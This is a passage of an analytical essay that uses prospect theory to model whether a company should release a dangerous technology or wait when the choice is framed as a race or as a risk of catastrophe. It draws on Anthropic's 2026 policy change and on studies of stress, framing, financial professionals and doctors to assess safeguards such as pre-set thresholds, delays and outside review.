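With even odds, the race frame favours going ahead and the catastrophe frame favours waiting. If the average loss stays at 30 while the odds vary, the race frame favours going ahead only when the chance of harm exceeds about one in four. Below that, the extra weight people give to small probabilities outweighs their reluctance to accept a sure loss. Framing the choice as a race therefore shouldn't, by itself, make a typical person gamble on an unlikely catastrophe.

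That conclusion depends on people noticing the small probability. Someone who treats a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe as impossible will go ahead in both frames, because they see only the benefit of doing so. The 1992 parameters may also be a poor fit for choices about extreme disasters.

The race frame is also persuasive partly because it makes losing the lead sound certain. If waiting brought an even chance of losing a lead worth 60, the average loss would still be 30, but the value of waiting would rise from −44.9 to −37.5. Waiting therefore looks worse when people are told they will fall behind than when they are told they may, even if the average loss is the same.

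### When waiting is not safe

The calculation treats waiting as free of any risk of catastrophe. That is wrong if a less careful rival goes ahead instead.

Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it changed its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

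Under the new policy, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument, but only as long as it believes its lead is significant. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

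Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic's announcement also mentions that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

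Now suppose that the rival stops if the company goes ahead, but goes ahead if the company waits, with the same 5% chance of causing the same catastrophe. In the catastrophe frame, waiting is now worth −66.7, while going ahead is still worth −50.9. In the race frame, waiting is worth −109.7 and going ahead is worth −69.8. Going ahead has the higher value in both frames because the rival's response changes the outcomes themselves.

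But the rival may not stop. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 9.75%. Waiting and going ahead then have the same average loss again, and the preferred choice depends on the frame.

| If the company waits, the rival goes ahead. If the company goes ahead: | Race frame: wait | Race frame: go | Catastrophe frame: wait | Catastrophe frame: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
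| The rival stops | −109.7 | −69.8 | −66.7 | −50.9 |
| The rival goes ahead too | −109.7 | −105.0 | −66.7 | −86.1 |

The race frame narrowly favours going ahead here, although the catastrophe is still unlikely. People give much more weight to an increase in risk from zero to 5% than to the next few percentage points. Once a rival has made catastrophe possible, a company's own contribution to the risk can seem minor.

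The argument about a careless rival therefore depends mainly on whether going ahead would stop the rival or only add to the danger, and also on how close the rival is. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and large enough for the United States to take precautions.

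Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. The question is useful because such a pause would remove both the threat of a careless rival and the risk of losing the lead. Someone who would still refuse must have other reasons, such as the benefits of AI or confidence that developers can build it safely. Amodei gives both reasons in his November essay, and Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain where the confidence comes from.

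Each competitor can also make the same argument about the other. If each believes it is the more careful one, both will go ahead, even if both would have preferred that everyone wait.

### What stress might change

Each view of stress can be expressed as a change to one part of the calculation. The changes below are illustrations, not estimates of what acute stress does, and they again assume the simpler case in which waiting is safe. In the catastrophe frame, waiting is always worth 0, so the table gives only the value of going ahead.

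| Assumption | Race frame, 5% risk | Race frame, 50% risk | Catastrophe frame, 5% risk | Catastrophe frame, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 parameters | Wait −44.9, go −69.8 | Wait −44.9, go −37.5 | Go −50.9 | Go −12.0 |
| Exponent of 0.70 instead of 0.88 | Wait −24.3, go −22.1 | Wait −24.3, go −17.9 | Go −12.7 | Go −6.5 |
| Loss aversion of 1.5 instead of 2.25 | Wait −29.9, go −46.5 | Wait −29.9, go −25.0 | Go −28.7 | Go −5.2 |
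| More distorted probabilities | Wait −44.9, go −84.0 | Wait −44.9, go −34.3 | Go −66.3 | Go −11.3 |

If stress strengthens the usual pattern of caution over gains and risk over losses, the value function becomes more curved. With an exponent of 0.70, a loss of 600 seems about 8 times as bad as a loss of 30, compared with about 14 times under the 1992 parameters. The race frame then favours going ahead even at a 5% risk, while the catastrophe frame still favours waiting, so this effect of stress would make the choice depend on the wording.

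The exponent would have to fall below about 0.73 for this to happen, a drop of 17%. Based on Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' results, cold-water stress is unlikely to lower it by more than about 5%, though they measured curvature mainly in choices about gains.

If stress pushes people towards risk by making losses less painful, it doesn't change their preference in the race frame, because loss aversion cancels out when there is nothing to gain. In the catastrophe frame, going ahead becomes less unattractive, but people still prefer to wait. To reverse that choice at even odds, loss aversion would have to fall below 0.93, so that losses counted for less than equal gains. Making the prize more attractive has the same effect on the choice as reducing loss aversion.

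A smaller change in loss aversion could alter the choice if going ahead were a better bet. Suppose it offered an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 15, measured from "safe so far". With loss aversion of 2.25, going ahead is worth −2.7, so the person waits. Lowering loss aversion to 1.5 raises that value to 1.0, and the person goes ahead.

The view that cortisol makes people cautious is harder to apply here, because its main evidence concerns gains. Cortisol may make people exaggerate small probabilities, as it seemed to do in men after a week. The last row of the table models this by lowering c in the weighting formula from 0.69 to 0.60 for losses and from 0.61 to 0.52 for gains. A 5% chance of catastrophe then counts for 13.4% instead of 11.1%, which favours waiting in both frames. If the chance of harm is 50%, the same change makes going ahead slightly more attractive, because that chance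 gets less weight.

The other change after a week on hydrocortisone was stronger curvature over gains, which makes people more cautious when they could win money. If curvature also increased over losses, people would be more inclined to go ahead when the choice is framed as a lost race. No experiment has shown this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that caution over gains extends to every decision.

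If stress leaves risk preferences unchanged, all the values stay the same. Stress could still make people choose less consistently, although the experiments that measured consistency mostly found no decline. Suppose a person in the race frame waits 90% of the time when the risk is 5%. Under the choice formula that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used, halving her consistency would reduce this to 75%, making her seem bolder. At even odds, the same change would reduce how often she goes ahead from 66% to 58%, making her seem more cautious.

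### Experiments on racing

No published experiment seems to have tested one go-or-wait decision in both frames and also put some participants under stress. The nearest experiment on racing varied the size of the risk, not the wording.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

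The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely she was to suffer a setback and lose her earnings. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate gambling task would predict who chose Unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. When a player was level with her opponent and had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). After both had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each step she was ahead (p = 0.048). They conclude that fear of falling behind can lead to unsafe development even among people who don't especially like risk.

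The evidence about race position is weaker than the title suggests. The result was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had just done. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

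The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the extra points at no risk. That incentive can explain the choice without fear or a reference point. It would disappear in a real catastrophe if the losers of the race suffered as much as the winner, as they might.

Surveys come closer to testing the effect of wording. In an experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers showed Americans different messages about a U.S.-China AI arms race. Most messages hardly changed opinions, but one about the dangers of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This suggests that talk of danger can affect opinions, but the message did more than redescribe the same outcomes, because it gave people an argument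 they may not have considered.

Polls show that many Americans hold both concerns. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a March 2025 survey, found majority support both for keeping the American lead and for stricter safety rules, but most voters chose safety when they had to pick one. An earlier poll reported by TIME found that a large majority doubted the case for racing ahead without regulation to compete with China. Answers to a question that mentions both the lead and the danger show which matters more to people, but not how they would answer if they heard about only one.

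A direct test would use the outcomes in this section's first table. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear "you hold the lead" or "you are safe so far", and to go through a stressor or a harmless procedure. Everyone would see the same probabilities, some near 5% and some near 50%. If stress strengthens the framing effect, it should widen the difference in choices between the two descriptions. Robinson and colleagues ran the closest existing test, with sums of money and the threat of a shock, and found that the threat did not widen this difference.

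## Whether the laboratory results carry over to experts who decide for others

Most participants in experiments on acute stress and gambles were students. Their average age was about 21 in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, by Bendahan and colleagues, and about 22 in the experiment by Buckert and colleagues. Participants chose alone and mostly for themselves, with small sums at stake, within about an hour of a single stressor. An executive deciding whether to release a dangerous technology has experience, decides with colleagues on behalf of other people, doesn't know the odds and may have been under pressure for weeks. Any of these differences could change how stress affects the decision.

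### Financial professionals and an imagined crash

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, tested 162 financial professionals at a trade fair. Some watched an animated chart of a booming stock market and answered questions about how they would invest during a boom. The others did the same for a crash. Everyone then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to put into an asset with an even chance of paying back two and a half times the investment or nothing. Each franc invested returned 1.25 francs on average, so someone who cared only about average earnings would have invested everything.

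The professionals who had thought about a boom invested 58% of their money, and those who had thought about a crash invested 45%. Across this task and a similar one with unknown odds, the difference was about 10 percentage points after the researchers controlled for age, sex and experience (p = 0.020). Experience didn't weaken the effect, which was slightly but not significantly stronger among those who traded often or did well on a financial test.

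Cohn and colleagues had no neutral group, so the crash chart may have made people cautious or the boom chart may have made them bold. Looking at a chart is also a much weaker experience than giving a speech to an unresponsive panel. They asked people how they felt but did not measure cortisol or heart rate, so their experiment is better evidence about emotion than about the stress response.

Cohn and colleagues think fear explains the result. The crash group reported more fear (p = 0.023), and more fearful people invested less. They calculate that an average amount of fear, compared with none, lowers investment by 4.4 points, or 44.5% of the difference between the groups. But thinking about a crash instead of a boom raised fear by only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. Each point of fear went with 2.7 points less investment, so the extra fear accounts for about 1.3 points of the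 10-point difference between the groups. Cohn and colleagues reply that people can't report their emotions precisely, which would make fear look less important than it is.

Cohn and colleagues tested fear directly in 41 students, who made 84 investments while expecting either painful or mild electric shocks. Expecting painful shocks reduced the share they invested from 54.5% to 50.8% in the first half of the experiment and from 48.7% to 44.0% in the second (p < 0.001 overall). Having just felt a shock made no difference. Robinson and colleagues found little sign that the threat of a shock changed how often people gambled, but they used imaginary money and shocks that were unpleasant rather than painful, whereas Cohn's students could lose money they had already received.

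Attempts to repeat the crash experiment with other people have not reproduced its result. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, found no effect on students' investments and no systematic change in their emotions. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people in total. Each experiment was large enough to have about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. None found that thinking about good or bad experiences changed how much risk people took, even when it changed their emotions.

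Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or that only professional investors react this way. They also question the role of fear. In the experiments that succeeded in changing people's general mood, those who felt better took more risk, but among the stressed participants in von Helversen and Rieskamp's experiment, those in a worse mood took more risk. Researchers therefore can't yet use mood to predict how a stressed expert will choose.

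### Small sums and irreversible harm

Bendahan's participants received 45 francs for attending and could earn up to 35 more from their choices. In Buckert's experiment, the largest possible loss in the loss-only choices was worth €15. Participants whose points added up to a loss did not have to pay, but nobody told them this beforehand.

People who lose €15 can earn it back, but a company that causes a catastrophe can't undo it and may get no later chance to offset the loss. Someone might therefore accept a small gamble because its average return is good, but refuse one that risks catastrophe and has the same average return. Refusing would not show that their attitude to risk had changed, since the second gamble could also deprive them of every later opportunity.

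Comparing the crash experiments gives only a rough idea of whether larger stakes matter. Cohn's professionals started with 200 francs and could win up to 500, but only one in five received the money. Alempaki's participants started with the equivalent of $2, and Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann's students with €25, again paid to one in five. Neither of the last two groups showed an effect, so raising the stakes from $2 to €25 was not enough to produce one. Cohn's larger stakes may still have mattered, but his participants also differed from the students in being professionals.

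Researchers can study much larger outcomes only by using hypothetical choices, as when they ask doctors about life and death. People may choose differently when the outcomes aren't real.

### Unknown and disputed odds

The chance that a new technology will cause a disaster is usually disputed, and laboratory tasks with unknown odds only partly reproduce that situation. Cohn and colleagues used a box with an unknown mixture of coloured balls, and the imagined crash reduced investment about as much as it did with known odds (p = 0.368 for the difference). Buckert and colleagues covered part of the information about the odds, and stress did not change participants' dislike of unknown odds.

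Participants in these tasks cannot debate the odds, examine evidence about the balls, consult a specialist or dismiss a warning. Outside the laboratory, stress or prolonged pressure could affect any of these activities and so change a decision without changing anyone's risk preferences.

Even a small change in the estimated risk can matter more than the changes in preferences that experiments have found. In the earlier example of the company and its rival, a typical person who sees waiting as losing the race will still wait if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but will go ahead if she comes to think it is slightly below 2.5%. Experts can easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

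### Weeks of pressure

In *Market shocks and professionals' investment behavior*, Huber, Huber and Kirchler (2020) tested financial professionals before and during a real crash. In December 2019, when markets were calm, 202 professionals took part in an online investment experiment. In the second half of March 2020, after European share prices had fallen by 36% in a month, another 113 did the same experiment. The first group invested 77% of their money in the risky share, and the second invested 68%.

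The professionals made similar forecasts for the share in both months but rated it as less risky in March. The researchers think the share seemed mild compared with the real market. People can therefore become more cautious while seeing less danger in a given risk. After weeks of alarming events, a hazard that would once have shocked an expert might seem ordinary.

The experiment can't show that stress caused the change. No one took part in both December and March, and professionals who had time for an experiment at the height of a crash may differ from those who took part in a quiet month. Huber and colleagues found no significant differences in the two groups' backgrounds, however. They also tested 498 students, who invested about as much in March as in December. The pandemic disrupted the students' lives too, so the professionals may have been reacting specifically to the market.

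Huber and colleagues cite other comparisons from the same period, which had conflicting results. Students in Wuhan who were more exposed to the pandemic put less of an imaginary sum into a risky asset, another group of students became more tolerant of risk, and a study of professional traders and students found no change between 2019 and April 2020.

Greater caution during a long crisis would fit the result of the eight-day hydrocortisone experiment. But both results concern investing money at a profit, and neither experiment tested how people choose when they see only losses, as someone may after a month of being told that a rival is about to overtake her.

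### Framing among doctors

Doctors regularly choose between options that may both lead to death. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and their colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

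| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment itself | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, across three groups, 75% of people chose surgery after reading about survival and 58% after reading about deaths. The survival description made surgery considerably more attractive to every group, including physicians.

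Fewer people chose surgery, which carries the immediate risk, when the outcomes were described as deaths. This looks like the reverse of the disease problem, in which people gambled when they read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues explain that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths seems larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors.

Prospect theory's value function leads to the same answer. With an exponent of 0.88 and outcomes counted in deaths, surgery's early disadvantage (10 deaths against none) is 7.6 and its advantage after five years (66 deaths against 78) is 6.3. Counted in survivors, the early disadvantage shrinks to 5.1 and the later advantage grows to 7.1. This simple calculation leaves out the one-year figures, but it shows why mentioning losses doesn't always make people take more risks. The effect depends on which difference lies closest to the reference point.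 For a company considering a dangerous release, the difference between no deaths and a few may matter more than a later advantage over a rival.

Macchi and Zulato think the cause is simply that people misread the numbers. The 32 patients who die within a year of surgery include the 10 who die during treatment, but some participants added all the figures and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. Among 150 students, 81% chose surgery after reading about survival and only 20% after reading about deaths. Statistics students were affected about as much as everyone else.

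In their next experiment, Macchi and Zulato told participants that 10 patients would die during surgery, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. The framing effect disappeared, but with about 45 people reading each version, they could easily have missed a difference as small as the original 17 points. They reached the same conclusion after a third experiment with 430 people, so at least part of the effect seems to come from confusing numbers.

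The wording of much simpler statistics also affects doctors. *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* describes a postal experiment in which 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients judged a new drug that raised survival from 94% to 96%. Among patients, 52% considered it more effective than the old drug when they read these survival rates, 67% when they read the equivalent death rates, and 89% when they read the percentage reduction in deaths. Doctors' answers did not differ significantly from patients' in any version. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to prevent wording from influencing people's judgments, though the doctors in this experiment were answering a questionnaire rather than prescribing the drug.

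Less is known about doctors who work under acute pressure. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, found three studies that reported framing effects. In one of them, five of ten interviews included examples of framing. Interviews can show that framing effects occur, but testing whether pressure makes them worse requires a calm comparison group. None of these studies of doctors or investors exposed experts to a stressor and then had them choose between falling behind a rival and risking a disaster.

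### Deciding for others and in groups

McNeil's physicians imagined that they were the patients, so we can learn little even from this experiment about how experts choose for somebody else. The 2025 review mentions a discussion of extremely premature babies, for whom parents and doctors must decide together. It suggests that the wording and order of the information can affect both groups, but doesn't compare their decisions with ones they would make for themselves.

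Bendahan and colleagues come closest to testing how stress affects decisions that have consequences for others. Their stressed participants accepted worse odds than unstressed ones when a gamble would cost a stranger money. If this extends to experts, stress might lead them to give too little weight to a danger that falls mostly on outsiders. But an anonymous stranger who stands to lose 10 francs is very different from a patient or the public, for whom the decision maker may be legally responsible.

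Bendahan's and Buckert's participants also went through the stressor in groups but then chose individually, so the results can't show whether colleagues deciding together would have corrected one another or become more extreme.

Majority voting could magnify the effect of wording. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure programme after reading about lives saved and 22% after reading about deaths. If five such people voted independently, a majority would choose the sure programme about 86% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. The gap would grow from 50 percentage points to 79, although no individual had become more sensitive to wording.

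Members of a real committee talk before they vote. If one sees waiting as losing a race and another sees going ahead as risking a catastrophe, they may realize through discussion that they are describing the same outcomes. If everyone starts from "we hold the lead", they may not notice that the outcomes can be described another way. Adding members therefore helps only if some of them see the decision differently.

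### Describing the choice both ways

Researchers can't say which way stress will push an expert, so the most useful safeguards are those that would help either way. One is to write down the outcomes from both reference points, as in the earlier table of the company's choices. An expert who prefers to go ahead in one version and to wait in the other knows that her choice depends on the wording.

The drug experiment provides some support. Participants who received full information instead of a single figure made judgements similar to those of people who had read only the death rates. Among patients given full information, 71% considered the new drug more effective. Full information seems to have prevented the low ratings that survival figures produced and the very high ones that came from the proportional reduction in deaths.

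But showing both frames doesn't guarantee a neutral judgement. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read both survival and death rates were more inclined to choose surgery than those who read only death rates, as were people who read only survival rates. Reading both rates brought people closer to the death-rate version in one experiment and to the survival version in the other. A committee that uses both descriptions may still be swayed by whichever is more vivid or comes first.

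Macchi and Zulato's second experiment suggests that clearer numbers may help more. For a go-or-wait decision, this would mean stating whether the 5% risk applies to each release or to the whole programme, and whether it includes the risk from a rival. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several framing effects in medical students and residents. But participants answered the questions before and after the training, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising them.

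None of these experiments tested whether the methods work under stress. Acute stress impairs working memory, so a stressed person may find it harder to keep two descriptions in mind, which is a reason to write both down before a crisis begins.

### Thresholds set in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what evidence would allow it to go ahead and what would make it stop. The timing of this decision might matter, since Bendahan's participants set a lower threshold for gambling right after a stressor than unstressed people did. If someone chooses the company's threshold under stress, the stress may therefore lower it, which deciding beforehand was meant to prevent.

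None of these experiments tested whether people who set a threshold while calm still follow it under stress. They may decide that the situation is exceptional, or interpret the evidence so that it falls on the convenient side of the threshold. Anthropic's old safety rules created an incentive for this kind of reasoning. Having an outside body measure the result would reduce the temptation.

A stop rule with a fixed threshold may be too strict a year later if researchers have found a good safeguard, or too lax if they have discovered a new danger. Companies can allow changes to the rule but require people to make them outside a crisis and explain them before seeing the next test result.

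### Delay and outside review

Postponing the decision gives the stress response time to fade. Bendahan and colleagues found that the early boldness had faded in the groups that chose later. They also cite two experiments in which stress changed how people treated others within the first hour but not several hours later. But an hour or two may not be enough, since Yamakawa and colleagues still found a change in choices after two hours.

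Cortisol from a single stressor would subside overnight, but no experiment mentioned here tested whether sleeping on a decision improves it. A delay also doesn't help much if the pressure continues. In a race that lasts for months, people may be as stressed next week as they are today, and the delay may even give them more time to worry about the rival.

Delaying the decision is also a short period of waiting, so it isn't neutral between going ahead and waiting. The loss depends on how fast the lead disappears. Suppose the company in the earlier example would lose its 30-unit lead evenly over 60 days. A day's delay would lose half a unit, so on average it would break even if the extra thought reduced the chance of a 600-unit catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. A 30-day delay would lose 15 units and would have to reduce that chance by 2.5 percentage points.

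Those figures assume that nothing bad happens during the delay. An ambulance crew can't wait for its stress hormones to settle, and a company may make things worse if it delays switching off a system that is already causing damage. A sensible rule would therefore let people stop something dangerous at once and require a delay only before they start or resume it.

If the decision makers have no time to recover, people who have not been through the crisis can review the choice. This suggestion is based on reasoning, since none of the experiments compared stressed people's decisions with and without such a review. Reviewers whose bonus or reputation does not depend on the race may also judge the danger differently for reasons unrelated to stress.

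Calm reviewers can still be misled by wording. McNeil's physicians had not been put under stress, but they were still influenced by whether outcomes were presented as survival or death rates. A company that briefs its reviewers only on how close the rival is will probably get a different answer from one that briefs them only on what could go wrong. It could instead give each briefing to a different reviewer, ask both for a decision before they talk to each other, and re-examine the outcomes if they disagree. This takes time and requires sharing sensitive information with people outside the project.
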